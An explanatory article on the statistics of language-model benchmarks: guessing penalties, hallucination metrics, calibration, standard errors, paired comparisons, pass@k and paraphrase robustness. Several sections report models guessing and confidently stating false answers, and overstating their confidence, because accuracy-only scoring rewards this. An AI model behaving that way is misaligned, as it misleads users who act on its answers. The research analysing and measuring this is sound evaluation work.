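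Yang and Wang conclude that models with equal scores get different questions right. Their figures only partly support this, because two models can also disagree by choosing different wrong options. Two models that each score 30% could disagree on 66% of the questions even if they get exactly the same questions right. The conclusion is safer for strong models. If two models each score 70% and disagree on 38% of the questions, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 16% of the questions.

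How a model's errors are distributed matters when researchers use it to label data. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study in which a model reads patients' records and marks who had a bad reaction. The true effect of the drug was 1.0. A model with 85% accuracy and random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. Two models with about 94% accuracy led to estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, because one missed more reactions among patients who took the drug and the other among those who didn't.

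They also had eight language models score pupils' essays from a real trial of a reading programme in 30 US primary schools. The programme's estimated effect on writing was 0.44 with human scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. Scores from gpt-oss-120B correlated best with the human ones, but those from Gemma 3 27B gave the estimate closest to the original.

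## Wrong answers, blank answers and stated confidence

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess, or it can abstain by declining to answer or admitting that it doesn't know. A wrong answer and an abstention both score 0 for accuracy, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it, however unlikely it is to be right. The difference often matters a lot to users, because they may act on a wrong answer.

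Suppose model H answers every question on a 100-question test, while model J leaves 35 blank.

| | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Blank | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Share of its answers that are right | 60% | 85% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 45 |

H leads by five points on accuracy, but J leads by 25 if each wrong answer subtracts a point. J could overtake H on accuracy by guessing on its 35 blanks and getting six right. The other 29 guesses would be wrong, and its right-minus-wrong score would fall from 45 to 22.

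### Setting the penalty

Let L be the number of points a wrong answer costs, and let p be the model's chance of being right. An answer then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, while a blank earns 0. Answering is worthwhile when

p > L/(1 + L)

If a tester wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold t, the right-hand side must equal t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

At a confidence threshold of t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Ordinary accuracy has a threshold of 0, so wrong answers lose nothing. A threshold of 0.25 gives a penalty of a third of a point, which cancels out the expected gain from random guessing among four options.

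| Chance of being right | Average mark, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With a penalty of 3, H's total falls to −60 and J's to 25. H stays ahead only if the penalty is below a sixth of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 14%.

### The case against right-or-wrong scoring

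A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that scoring rules like accuracy help to keep hallucinations common. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model first learns to predict text, and this leaves it with errors even if all the text is true. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.
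2. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. But under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best response. Whatever the model believes about the answer, some guess has a chance of earning a mark and an abstention has none.
3. Developers choose data, training methods and models partly by their benchmark scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a false claim. They conclude that another specialised hallucination test would achieve little while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, as some human exams do, so that a model can adjust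 how often it guesses.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls this an open rubric and tests it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It compares each model's ordinary answers with a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated penalties of 1, 3 or 9, the method scored higher than the ordinary answers for all four models. With penalties of 3 and 9, the ordinary answers scored below zero, worse than leaving every question blank.

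The method also won with no penalty, but only in a form where the model could not abstain and instead chose the better of its two answers.

There is an incentive to guess, but it is less clear how much hallucination it explains. The experiment shows which method a scoring rule would favour, but it does not show that developers would produce more reliable models if they changed the rule. Developers facing similar benchmarks have also built models that behave very differently. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% of SimpleQA's questions unanswered, while GPT-4o left only 1% unanswered.

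Another objection is that a test of ability should ask for a model's best guess. An open rubric allows this too, since a tester can set the penalty to zero and tell the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues object only to scoring every test this way.

They also list limitations of their own. Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and how strongly the model hedged. It also works poorly for long responses, such as a biography with one false date among many true ones. A penalty should ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer would do, but that harm depends on the use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing a lift's weight limit.

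### SimpleQA's three grades

SimpleQA's "not attempted" grade already separated abstentions from errors in 2024. Besides accuracy, Wei and colleagues reported the share of a model's attempted answers that were right. They combined the two into an F-score, calculated in the same way as SQuAD's F1. If a model attempts m of n questions and gets c right, this simplifies to

F = 2c/(n + m)

H's F-score is 120/200 = 60%, and J's is 110/165 = 67%. The F-score discourages guessing only weakly. If a model attempts one more question and has a chance p of being right, the denominator grows by 1 and the numerator grows by 2p on average, so the attempt raises the score whenever p is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 38% therefore gains by guessing when it is 20% sure. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the F-score can reward guessing and suggested a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead.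 The last column below applies a penalty of 1 to their results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8% | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0% | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2% | −14.5 |

GPT-4o is ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on accuracy and F-score but well behind it when wrong answers are penalised. On the penalised score, GPT-4o is also behind Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only one question in twenty correctly. A model that abstained every time would score 0 and beat all four. Few users would want Haiku as a source of facts, so a penalised score can't replace accuracy.

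Separating wrong answers from blanks also makes the grading instructions more important. One SimpleQA question asks for the exact date of a Gold certification for the album *Cry Pretty* (23 October 2018). A response of "October 2018" is incomplete but doesn't contradict the key, so by Wei and colleagues' definition it counts as not attempted. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information in a model's parameters, uses the same three grades but tells its grader to mark incomplete answers as incorrect. This choice doesn't affect accuracy, but it changes any score that penalizes wrong answers.

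Penalizing wrong answers also increases the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. If the grader marked a perfect model wrong on all of them, its accuracy would fall only to 97%, but with a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, its score would fall to 0.97 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.70.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience makes the penalty part of its main score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which instructed models to answer only if they were confident. The partially correct grade is for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the key is 24.8. With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the net score is

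100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

It runs from −100 to 100, and only the incorrect answers lose points. The benchmark also has a hallucination rate:

i/(p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it left blank. It is easily mistaken for the share of the model's answers that are wrong. 60% of H's answers are right, but its hallucination rate is 40/40 = 100%. J's is 10/45 = 22%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low hallucination rate of 26% in the original results, but its accuracy was only 16%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it got right.

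The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If J correctly answered 25 of the questions it had left blank, it would have 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 blank. Its hallucination rate would rise from 22% to 50%, even though it made no new errors.

The net score is 100 × (A − h(1 − A)), where A is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, both as fractions. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates of 64% and 81% gave them net scores of about 0 and −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but consider it rare in practice, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

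The leading models now score far above zero, but their ranking still depends on the measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but comes third on net score with 46. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on net score with 54 and has a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because its net score isn't among the top three.

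Fable and Carbon would tie if the penalty for a wrong answer were about half a point, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 35%. With a smaller penalty, Fable's extra correct answers outweigh its extra errors. Neither model is better at every threshold, and the net score's threshold of 50% suits only some uses.

Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its Intelligence Index and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. This avoids setting a penalty for each wrong answer, but choosing the two weights also requires a judgement about how much errors matter.

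### Calibration error

A model can only decide well when to abstain if it can tell how likely it is to be right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 75% of the questions where it gives a confidence of 75%. To measure this, a tester asks for a confidence figure with each answer and groups the questions by that figure. If group g has n_g of the n questions, an average stated confidence of s_g and an accuracy of a_g, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is

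E = √( Σ (n_g/n)(s_g − a_g)² )

Suppose model H, which got 60 of 100 questions right, gave these confidence figures.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 112.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 25 points | 187.5 |
| 55% | 20 | 5 | 25% | 30 points | 180 |

The last column adds up to 480, and the square root of that sum gives a calibration error of about 22 points. H is overconfident in every group. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Its stated confidence is always above 50%, so it would answer everything and score 20, whereas it would score 30 if it left the last group blank.

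A low calibration error doesn't mean the confidence figures are useful. If H had given 60% for every question, its error would be 0, but the figures wouldn't help a user tell which answers to trust. Accuracy also limits how large the error can be for an overconfident model. A model that always states 100% confidence has an error of 97 points if its accuracy is 3%, but only 30 points if its accuracy is 70%. A falling calibration error may therefore just reflect rising accuracy.

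In early 2025, Phan and colleagues reported calibration errors on HLE of 89% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3-mini and 73% for DeepSeek-R1, the lowest of the eight models. None of them had an accuracy above 14%, so they were giving high confidence figures for wrong answers.

HLE's selection of questions probably made these errors larger. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives a confidence of 80% on each of 100 candidate questions and gets 80 right. A filter that keeps only the questions the model gets wrong leaves the other 20. If the model repeats its answers and confidence figures on those, its calibration error is 80 points. As with accuracy, the effect should be weaker for models that weren't used in the filter.

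Whether a model looks overconfident also depends on how the tester measures confidence. Wei and colleagues used two methods on SimpleQA. In one, they asked for a best guess and a confidence percentage, and all the models they tested consistently overstated their confidence. In the other, they asked each question 100 times and measured confidence as the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. By this measure, o1-preview was close to calibrated.

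Confidence can also be measured by asking for one estimate of the score on a whole test. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, ChatGPT predicted it would get 22.7 questions right, got 16.3 on average, and estimated 22.9 when asked again afterwards. Human participants predicted 18.0 and got 15.5, but their estimate after the test was closer, at 16.7.

A model's stated confidence may not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On SimpleQA, answers with higher stated confidence were more often right. But *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant correlation between confidence and correctness for any of the five models whose figures it gives. For ChatGPT-5, the correlation was −0.09. Before using stated confidence to decide which answers to accept, a tester would need to check whether it predicts correctness on similar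 questions with the same prompt.

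## Sampling error, repeated attempts and rewordings

If a tester rebuilt a benchmark and ran it again, the same model would probably get a slightly different score. The new test might contain different questions of the same kind (question noise). The model might by chance give a different answer to the same question (answer noise), or the question's author might word it differently (wording noise). Published error bars often cover only some of this variation.

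### The standard error of one score

Suppose a test's questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and the model gets one attempt at each. The standard error is the typical distance between the model's score and its accuracy on the whole pool. For an accuracy of p on n questions, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of the time, the score is within 1.96 standard errors of the accuracy on the pool, so testers often add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% interval.

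| Score | Questions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 198, as on GPQA Diamond | 2.8 points | ±5.6 points |
| 68% | 1,000, as on HLE-Diamond | 1.5 points | ±2.9 points |
| 70% | 100, as on the invented test | 4.6 points | ±9.0 points |

Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

The formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%. A score of 50 out of 50 gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 94% would get a perfect score about once in 22 tries. The interval also doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key, and it assumes the questions are a random sample, which GPQA Diamond's filtered questions are not.

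### Why more runs help only so far

Let pᵢ again be the model's chance of a correct mark on question i. If the model takes the whole test r times, the standard error of its average score is

SE = √((V_q + V_a/r)/n)

Here V_q is the variance of pᵢ across questions, which produces the question noise. V_a is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which produces the answer noise. With a single run the two add up to p(1 − p), the figure in the simpler formula. More runs shrink only the V_a term, because repeating the same questions gives no information about questions that aren't in the test.

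The first section described two models with 70% accuracy on 100 questions. Model S gets the same 70 right in every run, while model T has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. After one run, both have a standard error of 4.6 points. After 16 runs, T's falls to 1.1 points, but S's is still 4.6 because its result on each question is the same in every run.

Most models fall between these extremes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that V_q is 1/12 and V_a is 1/6. On a test of 198 questions, this gives the following intervals.

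| Runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.0 points |
| 4 | ±4.9 points |
| 16 | ±4.3 points |
| Unlimited | ±4.0 points |

Treating 16 runs of 198 questions as 3,168 separate questions makes the interval too narrow, unless the model has the same chance of answering each question correctly. For a score of 80%, it gives an interval of ±1.4 points. If the model gives the same answers in every run, the correct interval is ±5.6 points, the same as for a single run.

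Some testers make a similar mistake by calculating error bars only from the differences between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for this. Such error bars are enough when only the questions in the test matter, as in a driving theory exam with a published list of questions. In NIST's terms, they measure the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

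Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but not necessarily its score more precise. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, a temperature of zero turns every pᵢ above one half into 1 and every other pᵢ into 0. The answer noise disappears, but V_q triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error is therefore the same as for one run at the normal temperature, and further runs can't reduce it. Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise was larger at 0.8, but the total hardly changed.

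### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. A model that misreads the passage will probably get more than one of its questions wrong. Suppose the 100-question test consists of 50 pairs, and a model always gets both questions in a pair right or both wrong. The test then has only 50 independent results, and the standard error of a 70% score is 6.5 points instead of 4.6.

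Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a formula from the social sciences that allows for such groups:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σᵢ (x_ic − A) )² )

Here x_ic is the mark on question i in group c, and A is the total score. The inner sum adds up the differences between each mark in a group and the average. These differences mostly cancel out if the marks are unrelated, but if the marks tend to rise and fall together, the sum is large and the standard error grows.

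Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column shows how many independent questions would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple SE | Clustered SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
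| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score, because it has so many questions per passage.

Different wordings of one question also form a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this with a bootstrap, which estimates error by repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing results, with repeats allowed. Each draw takes a whole question with all its paraphrases, because drawing paraphrases separately would treat them as independent.

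### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose two models each answer the same 198 questions once, with these results.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First model right** | 128 | 30 |
| **First model wrong** | 20 | 20 |

The first model scores 79.8% and the second 74.7%, a gap of 5.1 points. If the models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the gap would combine the standard errors of the two scores:

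√(2.85² + 3.09²) = 4.2 points

But an unusually easy set of questions would raise both scores, and much of that luck cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A paired comparison takes account of this by working with the difference on each question. That difference is +1 on the 30 questions only the first model got right, −1 on the 20 only the second got right, and 0 on the other 148. If b and c are the two counts of disagreements, the standard error is

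SE = √( ((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n ) = 3.6 points

The 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.9 to 12.0 points. The first model is probably better, but the results are compatible with no difference or a slight lead for the second.

The same two totals could have led to a different conclusion. If the first model had been right on 18 questions that the second got wrong, and the second right on 8 that the first got wrong, the gap would still be ten questions, but its standard error would be 2.6 points and the interval would just exclude zero. A paired comparison therefore needs the question-level results.

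A reader who has only the total scores can use a rule of thumb from Wang, who measured the paired standard error of the gap for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, it was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. So for two models with similar accuracy and one attempt per question, the gap should be wider than one model's 95% margin to count as more than sampling error. That margin is 5.6 points for scores near 80% on GPQA Diamond and 2.9 points for scores near 68% on HLE-Diamond. The two models in the example disagree more than a typical pair, so the standard error of their gap is larger than this rule gives.

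Extra runs are more useful in a paired comparison than for a single score. Models of similar ability tend to do worse on the same questions, so pairing removes much of the question noise, and most of what remains is usually answer noise, which extra runs reduce. For models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points for statistical significance. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to roughly 2 to 4.

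A tester can also work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula for one run gives

n = 7.85 × v/δ²

where v is the variance of the question-by-question differences. In the example v is 0.25, so detecting a 5-point gap would take about 785 questions. With 198 questions, the true gap would have to be about 10 points.

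Leaderboards compare many models at once, which produces more false alarms. Six models form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one pair looked significantly different. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models and applies it to six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Claims about which of two models ranked higher held up only when the analysis paired the questions and corrected for the number of comparisons.

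### At least one success, or all of them

Repeated attempts can also answer a different question from the one pass@1 answers. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct, averaged over the questions. pass^k is the chance that all k are correct. If attempts at the same question are independent,

pass@k = (1/n) Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k)

pass^k = (1/n) Σ pᵢ^k

Models S and T both have a pass@1 of 70%, but they separate as soon as k is above 1.

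| | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 70% | 70% |
| pass@2 | 70% | 91% |
| pass^2 | 70% | 49% |
| pass@5 | 70% | 99.8% |
| pass^5 | 70% | 17% |

T is far better if one success is enough, and S is far better if every attempt has to succeed. For each model, pass@2 and pass^2 add up to twice its pass@1, or 140%. So if two models have exactly the same pass@1, the one with the higher pass@2 must have the lower pass^2.

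pass@k suits tasks where something can pick out the correct attempt, such as a program that tests code. Someone who asks a factual question five times and gets five different answers has no such help. pass^k is more relevant when nobody will check the answer.

A tester usually makes m attempts at each question, where m is larger than k. If c of them are correct, the best estimate of pass^k for that question is C(c, k)/C(m, k), the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt is correct. A question with 12 correct answers in 16 attempts contributes 495/1,820, or 27%, to pass^4. Raising 12/16 to the fourth power would give 32%, and this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

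### Asking the same question in other words

Repeating a prompt doesn't show how a model would respond to a different wording of the question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured how models respond to rewordings on six benchmarks, with 18 to 21 models each. They define a question's accessibility as the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" are equivalent wordings.

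GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new wordings. Faghih and colleagues discarded those that were almost identical to the original, then had two other language models and a text classifier check that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators reviewed 1,072 pairs and agreed with these checks on 97% to 98% of them. Each question had at least five valid wordings, and the median was between seven and ten, depending on the benchmark. The models being tested chose the most probable word at each step, which removes most of the noise in their answers.

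A question is brittle for a model if the model answers some wordings correctly and others incorrectly. Each column of the table gives the median across models, so the brittle share doesn't always exactly equal the difference between the two columns before it.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Right on every wording | Right on at least one | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 49% | 19% | 77% | 55% |
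| MMLU | 71% | 46% | 87% | 37% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 84% | 69% | 93% | 24% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 74% | 58% | 84% | 24% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94% | 78% | 98% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | 3% | 0.5% | 7% | 6% |

SimpleQA's brittle share is low because most of these models, many of them small or old, failed its questions however they were phrased. On GSM8K, a typical model scored 94% but answered only 78% of the questions correctly in every wording. A model's result on the original wording can also be unrepresentative. On 15% of TruthfulQA's questions and 11% of MMLU's, the typical model got the original wording right and most of the other wordings wrong, or the reverse.

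These shares depend on the number of wordings. Adding another can turn a consistent question into a brittle one but never the reverse, so the brittle share can only rise or stay the same. A language model also wrote the paraphrases, and real users' phrasing may vary more or less than these do.

#### Near-ties between models

Faghih and colleagues then looked at 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most two points. They calculated each model's chance of succeeding on at least one of five wordings and its chance of succeeding on all five. In 62 of the pairs, or 53%, one model was ahead on the first measure and the other on the second.

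Much of this follows from arithmetic. When two models have the same average, the one that leads when all k wordings must succeed trails when one is enough, always at k = 2 and usually at k = 5. The size of the reversals is better evidence. In 11 pairs both gaps were above two points, and in 8 of these both were statistically significant. The largest reversal was between two Meta models on MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B. Their averages were within 0.1 points of each other, but the older model was 10.0 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed and 9.3 points behind when one was enough.

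Ranking all the models by accuracy still gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the share of questions they got right in every wording. Accuracy was a less reliable guide when two models had similar scores. In 40 of the 164 pairs within three points of each other on accuracy, the more accurate model got a smaller share of questions right in every wording, and the difference was significant in 16 of those 40.

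Measuring accessibility can also change how we judge an upgrade. Faghih and colleagues retested six Qwen3 models on MMLU with reasoning mode on. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 70% to 67%. The share of questions the models got right in at least one wording rose from 86% to 90%, but the share they got right in every wording fell from 52% to 41%. On GSM8K, reasoning raised accuracy from 90% to 93% and the share right in every wording from 71% to 78%.

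#### Wording or chance?

A model might answer two wordings of a question differently only because its answers vary even when the wording stays the same. To separate this variation from the effect of wording, Faghih and colleagues gave four models about 400 questions from three benchmarks. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to a question were more likely to get different marks when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's marks differed in 6.6% of cases when it answered the same wording twice and in 17.2% when the wording changed. The exception was a model that answered only about 1% of SimpleQA correctly, which left little room for its marks to differ.

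Trying each of five wordings once, instead of one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1 to 10 points and lowered the chance of all five succeeding by 0.5 to 11 points. Measuring pass^k on a fixed prompt therefore overstates how reliable a model is for people who word the same request differently.

Some brittleness is still due to chance, even when the model always picks the most probable word, because the software that runs it can introduce small differences. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the whole GSM8K test with four model configurations, 1% to 2% of the marks changed. These changes altered the measured accessibility of 6% to 12% of the questions, so part of GSM8K's 20% brittle share is probably unrelated to wording.

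#### Wording and error bars

The ordinary standard error partly covers the wording of individual questions, because each new question from the pool has its own wording. It doesn't cover anything that all the questions share, such as the instructions at the top of the prompt or the language model that grades the answers. A poor choice of these can push every mark in the same direction, and adding questions won't average out that error.

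Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates how much this matters when a language model is the judge. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for the choice of judge and prompt. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the amount of data grew, because the intervals narrowed while the shared error stayed the same size. Multiple-choice tests with a fixed answer key should be less affected, since they don't need a judge.

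### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of easy prompts by Kelly and colleagues, combines repeated attempts with changes to the question. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). In one prompt, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. To pass a family, a model must answer all four prompts correctly in all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

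Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass^4. The top five models have a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, but their family pass^4 averages 85.8% and ranges from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five score 100% on family pass@4, which requires only one success in four attempts. The gap between the two family measures ranges from 7.6 points for the best of the 18 models to 80.1 points for the worst.

The choice of prompts makes failures more common than they would be on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy for people and make a model's failure look absurd. HLE's filter was similar, but here one wrong answer was enough, so the set also includes prompts that models usually get right.

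#### Reliability or magnified errors?

A stricter rule lowers the score even if the model behaves the same way. Suppose a model gets 97% of its answers right, about the average for the top five. The share of families it passes then depends on how its errors are spread across them.

| Where the wrong answers fall | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| One in each failed family | 52% |
| At random | 61% |
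| All 16 in each failed family | 97% |

If errors were random slips, family pass^4 would be about 61% and would contain no information beyond pass@1. The actual average is much higher, at 85.8%, so the errors are concentrated in certain families. Faisal reports that the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a pass@1 of 97.8% and a family pass^4 of 92.4%. It therefore got an average of between four and five of the 16 answers wrong in the families it failed. If its errors were random slips, that average would have been just over one.

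So the measure does reflect something about where models fail. The score drops from 97% to 85.8% because it counts families instead of answers, and a family with one wrong answer out of 16 counts the same as a family with 16 wrong answers. The drop doesn't show that models are more erratic than their accuracy suggests, and they are in fact less erratic than they would be if their errors were random.

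People would also score much lower under this rule. Faisal reports that the human raters who tried the original prompts answered correctly 90.8% of the time on a single attempt. If their errors were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Human errors probably cluster too, so the true figure would be higher. Still, a person's score on the same measure would be a fairer comparison than a perfect score.

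The rule also widens the differences between models. Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 12 points on family pass^4, but by no more than about two on pass@1. This makes it easier to see differences near the top of the scale, where pass@1 has little room left. However, the error bar is also wider, because there are only 136 families. At 85.8%, the 95% interval is about ±5.9 points. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind calculated its intervals with a bootstrap that draws whole families.

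All-must-succeed scoring (pass^k) is informative when a model has to handle the same request again and again, as when a company uses it to read thousands of nearly identical forms. For tasks made up of different questions, the chance of getting everything right can be estimated from accuracy alone. Models S and T have pass^4 scores of 70% and 24%, but each has about a 24% chance of correctly answering four different questions chosen at random. Rojas argues that a model with a pass@1 of 96% to 98% can still fail most multi-step tasks. This also follows from accuracy alone. At 97% per step, the model fails most tasks of 23 or more steps if errors are independent and any single error makes the task fail.

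A tester can separate consistency from accuracy by measuring how often a success repeats. Faghih and colleagues calculate this as the chance that two wordings both succeed, divided by the chance that one does. With repeated attempts instead of wordings, the ratio is pass^2 divided by pass@1, which is 100% for S and 70% for T. The ratio still depends partly on accuracy, because it can't be lower than pass@1. A model that is right 97% of the time will repeat at least 97% of its successes, however its errors are distributed.

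## Comparing scores measured under different protocols

Kelly and colleagues counted attempts strictly, which lowered every model's score on Humanity's First Exam. The number of attempts is only one setting in a protocol. When two published scores come from different protocols, some of the gap between them may come from the settings rather than the models.

### The settings that have to match

| Setting | How it can move a score |
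|---|---|
| Question version and subset | Correcting the answer key usually raises scores. Leaving out hard questions, or images for a model that can't read them, also raises them. |
| Prompt and solved examples | Solved examples show the model what form of answer the grader expects, which mainly helps weaker and older models. |
| Reasoning budget | More reasoning before the answer usually helps, up to a point. |
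| Tools | Web search can find facts and running code can prevent slips in calculation. |
| Sampling settings | The temperature affects questions the model is unsure about, so the score can move either way. |
| Attempts and voting | Needing one success in several attempts raises the score, and needing all of them lowers it. |
| Grader | A strict grader rejects rounded or incomplete answers that a lenient one accepts. |
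| API provider | The company whose servers run the model may cut responses short or ignore a setting. |
| Failed calls | Counting a failed request as a wrong answer lowers the score. |

The reasoning budget is easy to overlook because developers often put it in a footnote. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's launch comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%. Fable ran at a high effort setting called Xhigh, and Carbon ran at Medium. More effort isn't always better, since Fable scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than it did at Xhigh.

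The budget can matter much more on long tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the larger budget, so even the higher result understated what the model could do.

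Majority voting can raise or lower a score. The model attempts each question several times, and the tester marks only its most common answer. Suppose a model makes the same mistake whenever it gets a particular question wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, a vote over five attempts raises its chance of being marked correct to 68%. If it is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers that chance to 32%.

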